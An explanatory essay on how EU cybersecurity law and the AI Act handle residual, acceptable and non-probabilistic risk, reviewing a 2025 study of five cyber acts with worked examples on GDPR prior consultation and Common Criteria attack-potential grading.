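# Acceptable, residual and non-probabilistic risk in EU cyber law and in the AI Act's systemic-risk test

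## What the risk terms mean and which laws are involved

EU cybersecurity law is risk-based. It requires organisations to estimate what could go wrong, how likely that is and how much harm it would do, and to choose their protections accordingly. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, takes a similar approach. *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski, 2025) concluded that five EU cyber acts all understand risk as likelihood combined with impact, and that none of them addresses the risk left over after safeguards, the point at which that leftover risk becomes tolerable, or any way of judging risk without a likelihood. The paper did not analyse the AI Act, so finding out whether the Act shares any such gaps requires comparing the laws themselves.

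### Likelihood, leftovers and tolerance

Probabilistic risk is the likelihood of a harmful event combined with its severity. Cybersecurity specialists often write it as the probability that a threat occurs times its impact, and Ruohonen and colleagues looked for this formula, or something close to it, in the laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the use of "risk" to mean probability multiplied by severity entered risk analysis with a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety. If severity is measured in deaths, the risk of an accident is then the expected number of deaths. Many organisations use a cruder method, a risk matrix, which is a grid with grades of likelihood in the rows and grades of impact in the columns, and never calculate a product. The AI Act's general definition, in Article 3(2), allows both methods, since it mentions only a "combination"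 of probability and severity.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the defender has applied safeguards. Acceptable risk is risk that someone with the authority to decide has judged tolerable. Ruohonen and colleagues take both definitions from Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (RFC 4949, 2007). The glossary says a risk may be tolerated by a system's "user, operator, owner, or accreditor", where an accreditor is the official with formal authority to approve a system for operation. It adds, in a clause that Ruohonen and colleagues do not quote, that the usual reason for tolerating a risk is that an effective countermeasure would cost more, or be more difficult, than the expected loss warrants.

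Residual risk is the risk that remains, and someone must judge whether it is acceptable. Under the glossary's entry on accreditation, the approving authority must determine at the time of approval that any residual risk is acceptable. To do so it needs an acceptance criterion, a rule or line that separates tolerable residual risks from intolerable ones. *Acceptable Risk*, from the American standards agency NIST, includes such a criterion by defining acceptable risk as a level of residual risk that falls within the organisation's own risk appetite and tolerance.

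Both definitions come from organisations that protect their own systems, and they do not transfer easily to public law. A company that accepts a risk to its own servers bears the consequences if it is wrong, but when a manufacturer accepts a weakness in a baby monitor, the risk falls on families who were never asked. Moral philosophers treat risks that a person accepts as different in kind from risks that others impose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, and multiplying probability by severity does not capture the difference. Who may accept a residual risk is therefore about as important for a law as how much risk is acceptable.

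Shirey observes that some residual risk will remain even after all available countermeasures are in place. If a law does not set a criterion for accepting that risk, whoever puts the product on sale or keeps the system running still accepts it, but without a common standard.

### A worked example

Suppose a company faces a 10% chance each year of a data breach that would cost it EUR 1 million. Its expected loss is 0.10 × 1,000,000, or EUR 100,000 a year. Management has decided to tolerate an expected loss of no more than EUR 25,000 a year, and this limit is its acceptance criterion. A new safeguard cuts the likelihood of a breach to 2%. The residual risk is then EUR 20,000 a year, which is below the limit and therefore acceptable. Because the safeguard removes EUR 80,000 of expected loss a year, it is worth buying if it costs less than that each year.

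Now suppose that the company's analysts cannot vouch for the 2%. All they will defend is that the remaining likelihood lies somewhere between 0.1% and 20%. (The upper end is above the original 10%, so the first estimate was shaky too.)

| Situation | Yearly likelihood | Expected yearly loss | Within the EUR 25,000 line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10% | EUR 100,000 | No |
| Safeguard, single estimate | 2% | EUR 20,000 | Yes |
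| Safeguard, lowest estimate | 0.1% | EUR 1,000 | Yes |
| Safeguard, highest estimate | 20% | EUR 200,000 | No |

The formula's answer changes from accept to refuse at a likelihood of 2.5%. The analysts' range includes values above and below that figure, so the formula no longer settles the decision. Using the midpoint, roughly 10%, would produce an answer, but nothing in the evidence favours it over the rest of the range. A cautious manager might use the top of the range and refuse, and a bold one might use the bottom and accept. Either policy is workable, but the decision then depends on the manager's attitude to danger.

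### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists speak of a decision "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or only partly known. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew a finer distinction between three kinds of case, which van den Berg (2026) applies to cybersecurity in *Risk and uncertainty in the digital ecosystem*. In the first, such as throwing a fair die, anyone can calculate the odds in advance. In the second, such as a daily commute, the odds can't be calculated, but a traveller who records each journey time can soon predict the next one fairly well. In the third, events are so rare and so different from one another that past cases provide no basis for an estimate. Later writers call this Knightian uncertainty. Van den Berg reserves the word "risk" for the first two and criticises organisations for using it for the third as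 well, which gives them an illusion of control.

Van den Berg places much of cybersecurity towards the unpredictable end. One reason is that companies hit by a cyberattack often keep the details to themselves, partly for fear of damage to their reputation, whereas aviation has a public database of incidents and near misses going back to 1919. Digital systems also contain too many interacting parts to simulate realistically, and tests use the attack methods that testers already know. Human intention makes prediction harder still, because an attacker who finds one route blocked looks for another. A safeguard can therefore change the pattern from which the defender estimated the likelihood of an attack.

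Likelihoods can still be useful. Email spam was baffling in the 1990s but became largely predictable, because defenders collected enormous numbers of messages and spammers adapted too slowly to stay ahead. The distinction between risk and uncertainty is also less clear than the terms suggest. Outside textbook cases with coins and dice, hardly anyone knows a probability for certain. People choose to treat estimates as known because it is simpler, and this is often sensible.

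Some researchers respond to poor data by building better indicators. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) starts from much the same complaints as van den Berg, including that incidents are underreported and that attackers change faster than the statistics. It proposes a score that combines outside knowledge of threats with an organisation's own data. In an evaluation covering 15 organisations, those that adopted the method had fewer incidents and detected and handled them faster. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the sample is small and organisations willing to adopt such a method may be better run to begin with. The score also tracks exposure to attack rather than giving a probability that one could multiply by a sum of money.

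### Judging risk without a likelihood

"Non-probabilistic risk" has no agreed definition, as Ruohonen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They count a law as probabilistic if it contains the formula or a close variant, and as non-probabilistic otherwise. They allow that the ordinary risk matrix could belong to either category. The most useful meaning is risk that people judge without estimating its likelihood, which they do in several ways.

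Thresholds are the most familiar non-probabilistic way to manage risk. Engineers commonly build a bridge to carry two or three times the heaviest load they expect. Food toxicologists traditionally took the highest dose that had no observable ill effect in animals and allowed humans one hundredth of it. Neither rule requires an estimate of how often bridges collapse or food makes people ill, and both give some protection against dangers that nobody has thought of. But they are somewhat arbitrary, since someone has to choose the factor of three or one hundred. The AI Act also uses a threshold, based on the amount of computation used in training, to identify the most capable general-purpose models.

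Another way is to consider only severity, meaning how bad the worst outcome would be. The motive is respectable, since many people think that large disasters deserve extra caution. They would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies over a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, even though the expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and only 0.0005 in the second. Expected values cannot reflect that preference if every death counts equally. But nearly every activity could conceivably kill someone, so a rule that ignored likelihood and forbade all such activities would forbid driving through a town.

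A judgement by capability is based on what an attacker or an AI model can do. A locksmith can rate a safe by the tools and time a burglar would need to open it, without knowing how many burglars live nearby. This approach suits deliberate attacks, where frequencies are unreliable but skills and resources can be at least partly inspected. It leaves out motive and opportunity, so it can lead to alarm over an ability that nobody would ever use for harm.

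Imprecise probabilities are a borderline case of non-probabilistic risk. They express likelihood as a range instead of a single number, or more exactly as a set of probability functions that each fit the evidence. Each function gives its own expected loss, which is why the company above arrived at anything from EUR 1,000 to EUR 200,000. When the functions disagree about which option is better, the options may be incomparable. Critics object that this leaves decision-makers unable to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) defends it as an accurate reflection of weak evidence, which seems right as an account of belief. That defence is less helpful to a regulator, who must either let a product onto the market or keep it off.

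Possibility theory departs further from the formula by scoring each outcome between 0 and 1 according to how possible it is. The scores need not add up to 1, so "an attack" and "no attack" can both score 1, meaning fully possible. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) recommends this way of thinking for problems that involve an adversary, because it is always possible that no attack will happen, however determined the attacker is.

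Residual and acceptable risk are less closely tied to the probabilistic view than Ruohonen and colleagues present them as being. A bridge built for three times the expected load still has a residual risk, that of a load exceeding even that limit, and the factor of three works as its acceptance criterion. A law could therefore specify what risk may remain and who may accept it without using probabilities, or define risk by likelihood without mentioning acceptance.

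### The six laws

Ruohonen and colleagues chose five acts as the core of EU cyber law. The AI Act makes six:

- The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 protects the users of digital products and services through European security certificates, and its security requirements bind the companies that seek one.
- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 protects people whose personal data others process, and binds the organisations that decide on the processing or carry it out.
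- The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 protects the users of hardware and software that connects to a device or network, and binds manufacturers above all, with lighter duties for importers and distributors.
- The Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 protects essential services against natural disasters as well as human threats, and binds the member states and the operators that they identify as critical.
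- The NIS2 Directive of 2022 protects the networks and information systems on which important sectors depend, and binds the member states and the medium-sized and large organisations in those sectors, along with some smaller ones.
- The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and binds those who provide or professionally use AI systems as well as the providers of general-purpose AI models.

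Four of the six laws are regulations, which apply directly throughout the EU. The other two are directives, which apply through national laws that each member state has to pass, so a hospital in Denmark and one in Spain may face somewhat different wording.

### How secondary rules fill in a general law

In these acts, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, usually use broad terms such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" and leave much of the substance to secondary rules. Some of these rules are binding acts adopted by the European Commission. The Commission can supplement or amend non-essential parts of the law through delegated acts, to which Parliament or the Council can object. It can also set uniform conditions for applying the law through implementing acts, overseen by a committee of national representatives.

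The Commission asks the European standards bodies to turn legal requirements into technical standards. Companies do not have to follow these standards, but once the EU has published a reference to one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Codes of practice under the AI Act are also voluntary. Guidance from the Commission or supervisors binds companies even less, though a company that departs from it should expect questions.

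The Critical Entities Resilience Directive shows how important this second layer can be. Its Article 13 calls for measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", and Ruohonen and colleagues could not extract any concrete technical requirements from it. But the article also empowers the Commission to issue guidelines and technical specifications. The researchers warn that these could change their results, and that authorities and courts will ultimately resolve the ambiguities. Even if an act's articles never mention acceptable risk, it may operate alongside a standard that requires engineers to document and apply a risk acceptance criterion.

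The EU treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a subject for the legislature, and how much risk the public must tolerate may well be one of them. A standard or guideline also cannot lower a duty that the act imposes. If an engineer accepts a residual risk that the act does not permit, having followed a standard or guideline is no defence in court.

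## The 2025 study of five EU cyber acts

Ruohonen and colleagues released their study as a preprint in August 2025. Two of them work at the University of Southern Denmark and the third, Nielsen, at a Danish law firm. They examined how each of the five acts frames risk, whether the framings converge or diverge, and which qualifying words, such as "significant" or "appropriate", accompany them. They built a classification scheme with six dimensions and classified each act by interpreting selected provisions against the standard vocabulary of cybersecurity risk management.

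### The coding rules

The six dimensions are:

- the focal point of the risk concept, which can be attackers (threat-centric), the people or things that need protection (asset-centric) or the technology and its weaknesses (system-centric)
- the origin of the risks, either man-made only or including others such as natural disasters
- a probabilistic or a non-probabilistic understanding of risk
- whether the act acknowledges acceptable or residual risk
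- the type of security, which can be technical, organisational, human (covering insiders and staff whom an attacker tricks) or national
- the stage at which the risk matters, either while engineers develop a product or while someone operates it

An act may fall into several categories for focal point, type of security and stage, but into only one for each of the other three dimensions. This limit has a large effect on the results.

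Under the coding rule described earlier, an act can be classified as non-probabilistic only if it contains nothing like the likelihood-times-impact formula. The study found likelihood and impact in all five acts, so none could be classified as non-probabilistic, whatever else they contained. An act that defines risk by likelihood in one article and judges it by severity alone in another is still listed in the table as probabilistic.

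The researchers put acceptable and residual risk in one category, and an act would qualify by acknowledging either, explicitly or implicitly. In their conclusion, however, they report only that none of the acts mentions or discusses these risks explicitly. That is weaker than finding that no act meets the test, because a law can easily allow for remaining risk without using the term.

### The results

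| How the act treats risk | Acts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-centric | Cybersecurity Act | 1 of 5 |
| Asset-centric | GDPR, Cyber Resilience Act, Critical Entities Resilience Directive, NIS2 | 4 of 5 |
| System-centric | Cybersecurity Act, GDPR, Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 | 4 of 5 |
| Probabilistic | All five | 5 of 5 |
| Non-probabilistic | None | 0 of 5 |
| Acceptable or residual risk | None | 0 of 5 |

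The three missing notions take up two empty rows, one for acceptable or residual risk and one for non-probabilistic risk. The second row is empty because all five acts count as probabilistic, so only the first is a separate finding.

The wording of the acts supports the probabilistic label. Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Act links the assurance level of a security certificate to "the probability and impact of an incident". Article 25 of the GDPR refers to "risks of varying likelihood and severity" for people's rights and freedoms. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a cybersecurity risk by the likelihood of an incident and the magnitude of the loss or disruption, and the two directives use the same concept. The case is weakest for the Cybersecurity Act. The researchers object that it ties probability only vaguely to hypothetical attackers and leaves open what is at stake, so nobody can work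 out what "impact" means.

The Cybersecurity Act is also the only one of the five acts that the study classifies as threat-centric. A certificate at the "substantial" level concerns attacks by people with limited skills and resources, while one at the "high" level concerns state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. The act is system-centric too, because certifiers examine the technology itself. It is the only act that the study assigns to development alone.

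In the GDPR, the "assets" are human beings. The study acknowledges that applying this word to people is open to criticism, but keeps it for consistency with the risk management literature. The GDPR is also system-centric because Article 32 names measures such as encryption and testing. The Cyber Resilience Act is system-centric mainly because of its security requirements for products. It is also asset-centric because its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, present consumers, the internal market and the member states as needing protection.

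The Critical Entities Resilience Directive is the only act that covers natural disasters, the only one that the researchers connect with national security and the only one that is not system-centric. NIS2 falls into more categories than any other act because its provisions range from staff training to a European vulnerability database. The researchers classify NIS2 as dealing only with man-made risks, citing a recital that leaves other risks to other laws. That classification is debatable, because Article 21 requires "an all-hazards approach".

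The researchers see overall convergence among the five acts. The acts differ mainly in what they protect, and on that basis the researchers separate the GDPR from the two acts on products and the two directives on critical infrastructure. They also count the two gaps as convergence because all five acts share them.

The researchers divide the qualifying words into those that tighten a duty and those that relax it. The GDPR's "state of the art" tightens the duty because it rules out obsolete protection, but the same provision lets an organisation consider costs. "Appropriate" gives flexibility in most of the acts. Some words are undefined, including "imminent", "high" and "systemic" in the reporting rules of the Cyber Resilience Act, where a "systemic risk" is one that affects the whole internal market. The researchers warn against the "keyword trap" of drawing overly definite conclusions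 from individual words.

### Why the gap might matter

According to Ruohonen and colleagues, a probabilistic understanding of risk "entails also the further concepts of acceptable and residual risks". They do not explain why, but the earlier worked example shows the reason: the company could judge its residual risk only because its management had set a threshold of EUR 25,000. The five acts require organisations to assess likelihood and impact, but on this reading they neither set such a threshold nor require anyone to set one.

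"Entails" is a little strong, since a law can define risk by likelihood without mentioning acceptance. In practice, an organisation needs a concept of acceptable risk when it has finished its risk analysis and must decide whether to do more.

It becomes more pressing when several acts apply at once. The researchers suggest that a company could save effort by using a single risk analysis for the overlapping requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act and the two directives, but they add that this requires an understanding of acceptable and residual risk. For example, a manufacturer of network equipment that also runs its own data centre could list the same vulnerabilities for both activities in one analysis. But a weakness that the company can sensibly tolerate in its own guarded building may be intolerable in a device that it ships to thousands of customers. If neither act has an acceptance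 criterion, the company can't tell whether one conclusion will satisfy both.

The study suggests, only tentatively, that authorities consider whether the missing non-probabilistic notions could improve existing frameworks, particularly for risks that are not man-made. Those risks seem the wrong place to start, because floods and storms have long records from which to estimate a likelihood, whereas attackers change their methods in response to the defence. The study itself says elsewhere that analyses centred on attackers are difficult, and that one could regard the attackers, with their skills and resources, as a residual risk.

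### How firm is the finding?

The claim about residual risk under the Cyber Resilience Act comes from an earlier paper, *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK®'s Mitigations* (Ruohonen, Kang and Ramadan, 2025). It compared the act's essential cybersecurity requirements, sorted into twelve groups, with ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques and countermeasures that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. One author matched the countermeasures to the requirements and the other two reviewed the matches. They recorded four disagreements and settled them by discussion.

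Of the 44 countermeasures for ordinary enterprises, only three had no counterpart in the Cyber Resilience Act: a threat intelligence platform, a separate communication channel for use during an incident, and user training. The list for industrial control systems had one further unmatched category, "mitigation limited or not effective", which the study associated with residual risk. The claim that the act does not acknowledge residual risk therefore rests on one unmatched category in a technical catalogue.

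That is weak support for a statement about a whole act, because Ruohonen, Kang and Ramadan looked only at the essential requirements, which are mostly about what a secure product must do. A rule about remaining risk could also be in the provisions on the manufacturer's risk assessment. The later study keeps the qualification, stating that residual and acceptable risks go unacknowledged "with respect to its essential requirements". The same sentence extends the point to the GDPR and the Cybersecurity Act's certification scheme without further argument. The act-by-act analysis does not discuss the matter for the two directives, and their negative result appears only in the concluding summary.

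Ruohonen and colleagues considered only the risk-related parts they judged notable, since the acts have hundreds of articles and recitals between them. This selective reading is also riskier for negative results than for positive ones. A single phrase can show that an act contains likelihood and impact, but showing that it never acknowledges residual risk requires checking every article, recital and annex. The study describes no review of the codings like the one in the earlier paper.

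The study also excluded case law, so even a judgment on how much security is "appropriate" could not have changed the table. It left out the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for the financial sector, because it covered only acts that were not specific to one industry. It did not analyse the secondary rules either, and acknowledges that these may require an update to the taxonomy.

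### Missing words and missing functions

The five acts may still contain the ideas behind these terms even if they never use them. Some of the study's own material suggests this. A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act is meant to minimise certain risks, which implies that some will remain. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organisation need not notify the authority of a data breach that is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. This sets a level of risk below which the legislature does not require a report, though it does not permit the organisation to tolerate the breach. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities may withdraw or recall a product when its risk is significant, so there is at least some level of risk that a manufacturer cannot accept on its customers' behalf.

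The qualifying words may matter even more, because if "appropriate" and "proportionate" relax a duty, as Ruohonen and colleagues argue, they allow an organisation to stop before it has removed every risk. They are in effect very imprecise acceptance criteria. The study treats these words and the absence of acceptable risk as answers to separate questions and doesn't connect them.

The acts also contain judgements that do not depend on likelihood. The Cybersecurity Act distinguishes its higher certificates by attackers' capabilities. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, governments assess whether an incident at an operator would have a "significant disruptive effect", using criteria such as the number of users who rely on the service, the duration of the impact and the operator's market share. These criteria measure how severe a disruption would be, not how probable it is. The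 study describes both sets of rules, but under its coding rule neither could make an act count as non-probabilistic.

The best defence of the study is that when a concept has a function but no definition, someone else has to set the limit. Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Compliance and the Open Texture of Law*, observe that law is often vague, especially in novel cases, so organisations must interpret it before they can design ways to comply, and must plan under uncertainty. *Risk-Based Digital Compliance and Organisational Roles in EU Regulation* describes the usual pattern under the GDPR, NIS2, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), in which companies assess their own risks and choose controls in proportion to them, and accountability lies at the top of the organisation.

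Two manufacturers of electronic door locks might discover the same weakness, which a burglar could exploit with an hour's access to the lock. One redesigns the product. The other records that such attacks are rare, judges its existing protection appropriate and starts selling. Customers cannot see the difference, and an authority may not examine it until after a burglary. The second manufacturer will then have a record of its decision to present. Ruohonen and colleagues similarly interpret the GDPR's duty to "demonstrate" compliance as meaning that an organisation's measures and documentation should prove that it was not negligent. Such a record shows that someone made the decision carefully, but not that the remaining risk was low enough.

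The acts do allow some risk to remain, and in places their test for risk does not include likelihood. Given this reply, the study's evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the table, namely that the provisions it examines give no general rule for how much risk may remain or who may accept it. This vagueness can be useful because no single figure could suit both a hospital network and a toy, but it moves the decision from the legislature to companies and, later, to authorities and courts.

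### The AI Act and later work

Ruohonen and colleagues refer to the AI Act five times, always in passing. In the introduction, they cite research in which practitioners struggled to understand what significant harms and fundamental rights mean in the Act. They mention that other scholars have made a point about the AI Act similar to their own complaint about "impact" in the Cybersecurity Act. When discussing the GDPR's emphasis on the purposes of data processing, they see "a probabilistic association between a purpose and a risk" in both the GDPR and the AI Act. They deliberately omit the articles that connect the Cyber Resilience Act with the AI Act's high-risk systems, and expect no major effect on their results. They also note that the Digital Services Act uses "systemic risks" in a very different context from the Cyber Resilience Act, and add that the AI regulation "would be another good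 example" of overlapping risk concepts.

They never claim that the AI Act lacks acceptable, residual or non-probabilistic risk.

No one seems to have published a direct response to the study. The closest work is *Uncovering challenges of cybersecurity cross-regulation in EU legislation* by Canavese, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), which compares the AI Act with the Cybersecurity Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 and the EU's directive on radio equipment. They do not cite the study, and their comparison of risk management duties covers matters such as access control, supply chains and training, but not acceptable or residual risk. They also find less about risk in the Cybersecurity Act than Ruohonen's team did, saying that it discusses risk only indirectly and "at a very high level". Because they were asking which duties overlap, the absence of residual risk from their comparison does not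 confirm that the acts omit it.

The publication list *Jukka Ruohonen*, which runs to the end of 2025, includes the study only as a preprint but shows that the earlier paper on the Cyber Resilience Act appeared in conference proceedings. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would replace the Cybersecurity Act, and the same package includes amendments to NIS2, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). If Parliament and the Council adopt the package, two of the study's five acts will need to be coded again.

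## Remaining risk in the GDPR and attacker ability in the Cybersecurity Act

The GDPR has a procedure for risks that an organisation cannot bring under control, although the articles that create it never use the term "residual risk". Under the 2025 study's own coding rule, implicit acknowledgement of such risk is enough for an act to qualify. The Cybersecurity Act is harder to classify because it mentions probability but has products tested against attackers of a given ability.

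### From impact assessment to prior consultation

Article 35 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must carry out the assessment.

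In 2017, WP29, the joint working party of the EU's data protection authorities, issued guidelines to help controllers recognise a high risk in advance. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since replaced WP29. The guidelines list nine warning signs, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. A hospital's patient database has three, because it holds sensitive data about vulnerable people on a large scale. A single doctor's files normally need no assessment. Planned safeguards do not count at this stage, so a hospital can't skip the assessment by pointing to its encryption.

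In the assessment, the controller describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and sets out measures against them. WP29 notes that the controller assesses risk from the perspective of the people whose data it processes, whereas information security usually focuses on the danger to the organisation. The controller must also seek those people's views "where appropriate", and under the guidelines it should record its reasons if it decides against those views.

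Article 36(1) then requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing if the assessment indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". Taken literally, this would oblige a hospital to consult even after reducing a high risk to almost nothing, because the risk would have been high without the safeguards. The recitals support a narrower reading. Recital 84 refers to a high risk that the controller "cannot mitigate by appropriate measures", given the available technology and the cost, and Recital 94 to a risk that, in the controller's opinion, "cannot be mitigated by reasonable means". Neither recital contains the words "residual risk", but both describe one, because the risk stays high despite every reasonable safeguard.

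Data protection authorities use the term "residual risk" freely. Under the WP29 guidelines, a controller should consult the supervisory authority when "the residual risks are high", meaning that the controller has failed to reduce them "to an acceptable level". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation* interprets Article 36 in the same way, and the Greek authority, the HDPA, asks that each request describe the residual high risks in detail.

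Ruohonen and colleagues present consultation under Article 36 as a form of help from the authorities that follows whenever an assessment identifies a high risk. This is close to the literal reading, and it omits the condition that the safeguards have fallen short. That condition makes Article 36 a rule on residual risk.

### A hospital whose risk stays high

Suppose a hospital plans to put the genetic and health records of 400,000 patients into one system. The GDPR prescribes no risk scale, so the hospital chooses its own. It grades likelihood and severity from 1 to 4 and multiplies them, treating scores of 9 or more as high and 5 to 8 as medium.

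| Threat | Before encryption and access limits | After |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals a backup disk | 3 × 4 = 12 (high) | 1 × 4 = 4 (low) |
| An employee reads records without a medical reason | 4 × 4 = 16 (high) | 3 × 4 = 12 (high) |

Encryption protects against the thief, who gets only an unreadable disk. It does little about the risk from employees, who have to read records to do their jobs. The hospital limits most of them to the records of patients on their own ward, but emergency doctors must be able to open any record at any hour. The risk from employees therefore remains high, and the hospital has to consult the authority before the system goes live. WP29 gives a similar example of unacceptable residual risk, where the controller cannot reduce the number of people with access. It also warns that encryption is not necessarily an appropriate measure.

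The authority might advise the hospital to keep the genetic data in a separate store for the genetics clinic, and to have someone review every emergency access the next morning. If the hospital can then justify a likelihood of 2, the score falls to 8 and the hospital can go ahead.

The hospital could still have to reject the risk from the stolen disk, even though it scores low on the hospital's own matrix. In March 2026 the authorities adopted a standard form for impact assessments, for public consultation, and explained it in the EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). The usual method there is to multiply likelihood by severity, but according to a footnote, a risk may be unacceptable if its potential impact is very severe, however unlikely the event is.

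The older guidelines contain the same idea. WP29 describes two kinds of unacceptable residual risk: consequences that people may never overcome, such as a threat to their lives, and harm that is obviously going to happen. It joins them with "and/or", so either can be enough. The EDPB also asks controllers to consider harm that arises when a system works as designed, for instance because it keeps data for too long. Likelihood contributes little there, since the danger is part of normal use. So although the study classified the GDPR as probabilistic, the guidance on it includes an acceptance criterion that sometimes depends on severity alone.

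### Who may accept what is left

After a controller requests consultation, the authority has eight weeks to give written advice and can extend this by six weeks, according to DATUREX's *Art. 36 GDPR Prior consultation*. It has to advise only if it thinks the processing would infringe the GDPR, for example because the controller has not sufficiently mitigated the risk. It can also use its other powers, including a ban on the processing. Under Recital 94, it keeps those powers even if it misses the deadline, so a controller cannot treat a lack of response as approval.

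The authority is therefore not an accreditor as Shirey's glossary defines the term, because it does not have to declare the remaining risk tolerable. A hospital that hears nothing from the authority and goes ahead is still responsible. Article 36(5) allows member states to set a stricter rule, requiring prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, including public health. In a country with such a law, the hospital would need the authority's approval before going ahead.

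When the remaining risk is below the high level, the controller decides alone. The EDPB expects a responsible official, such as the chief executive, to approve the assessment formally. The controller can abandon the processing, consult the authority, proceed as planned or proceed on conditions. It chooses its own "risk acceptance levels" but must explain them.

The weak point of the procedure is that the organisation that wants the new system also decides whether the leftover risk counts as high. If the hospital had rated the likelihood of staff misuse at 2 from the start, the authority would have heard nothing. The authority could still demand the assessment later and dispute the rating, but the records would already be in use by then.

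The study's empty cell for the GDPR is therefore hard to defend. The regulation identifies a level of residual risk that a controller may not accept without consulting a designated body, but it provides no method for measuring that level. The rule also covers only processing that needs an impact assessment, so the standard for the ordinary security duties in Article 32 is still what is "appropriate".

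These provisions may change. In October 2026, the member states agreed their negotiating position on a package to simplify the data protection rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position does not change the current law.

### Three levels of assurance

The Cybersecurity Act limits risk through the strength of the attacker that a product has to withstand. Its certificates are generally voluntary. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, drafts a certification scheme for a class of products or services, and the Commission adopts it as an implementing act. Each scheme may offer one or more of three assurance levels. Article 52 defines them as follows in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's law database:

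| Level | What the evaluation aims to minimise | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks of incidents and attacks | Review of the technical documentation |
| Substantial | Known risks, and attacks by people with limited skills and resources | Search for publicly known vulnerabilities, and tests of the security functions |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same checks to a higher standard, plus penetration testing |

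In penetration testing, experts try to break into the product as an attacker would. A scheme may let manufacturers assess their own products, but only at the basic level and only if the risk is low.

Probability matters in choosing the assurance level, because Article 52(1) ties the level to the risk of the product's intended use. A card reader for a gym and one for a nuclear plant could therefore need different levels. Once the level is set, the evaluator does not have to estimate how many attacks the product will face.

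### How the Common Criteria scheme grades an attack

The Cybersecurity Act only contrasts attackers with "limited" and "significant" skills and resources, which is too vague for a laboratory to test. The EUCC, the EU's first cybersecurity certification scheme, is more specific. Its Article 3 requires evaluators to use the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security, and its handbook, the Common Evaluation Methodology.

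Under the methodology, evaluators look for ways to defeat the product and rate how demanding each one is. They award points for five things: the time an attack takes, the expertise it requires, the inside knowledge of the product it depends on, the access the attacker needs and the equipment involved. The total is the attack potential that an attacker must have to succeed. In the methodology's general table, the weakest point of the product determines the result:

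| Points for the easiest successful attack | Attack potential needed | Strongest attacker the product resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None of the graded levels |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | High |

For example, the easiest attack on a card reader that controls office doors might take two weeks (2 points) and a proficient technician (3) who uses public documentation (0), has easy access to a reader (1) and needs specialised equipment (4). The total is 10, so the reader resists attackers with basic potential but not those at the next level, enhanced-basic. If the manufacturer redesigns the reader so that the same attack takes an expert (6) two months (7), the total rises to 18 and the reader resists enhanced-basic attackers as well.

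The scheme ties these grades to the act's two upper levels. A product that resists basic attack potential can obtain a "substantial" certificate. A "high" certificate requires resistance to enhanced-basic, moderate or high potential, depending on how thorough the evaluation is. The redesigned card reader could qualify for the lowest tier of "high", even though an attacker of moderate potential would get in. Buyers who see only the word "high" may overestimate their protection unless they check which tier the evaluation covered.

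### What a certificate leaves uncovered

The most obvious gap is that an attacker stronger than those the certificate covers could still succeed. The Common Criteria call the weaknesses that only such an attacker could exploit "residual vulnerabilities". Evaluators list them in their report, and the product can still pass. In the redesigned card reader, the weakness exploited by the 18-point attack is a residual vulnerability if the certificate covers resistance only to attackers with enhanced-basic potential.

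This is a rule on residual risk, with an acceptance criterion expressed in points. It is in the secondary rules, which the 2025 study did not analyse, so it does not show that the study misread the act. But the act's two upper levels already imply it, because a promise to resist attackers with limited skills gives no assurance against more skilled ones.

Other gaps do not depend on the attacker's ability. An evaluation covers one version of a product in one configuration, and it makes assumptions about the product's surroundings, such as a locked server room. A customer who puts the server in a corridor loses part of the protection that the certificate describes. Evaluators can also miss a flaw, and researchers may later find a method that makes an old attack much easier. The act's checks for the absence of vulnerabilities cover only those "publicly known" at the time.

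The certificate also does not settle who accepts the remaining risk. The certification body confirms that the product meets the level, and the buyer decides whether that level is enough for the job. That is reasonable for an employer choosing a card reader, but less reassuring for the employees whose movements it records.

### Is this a non-probabilistic test?

The argument for calling the test non-probabilistic is that likelihood plays no part in the pass mark. Two locks with the same weakness receive the same score, even if burglars attack one daily and nobody has ever attacked the other. The evaluator judges what an attacker would have to be able to do, and so cannot excuse a failed penetration test because few people would attempt the attack.

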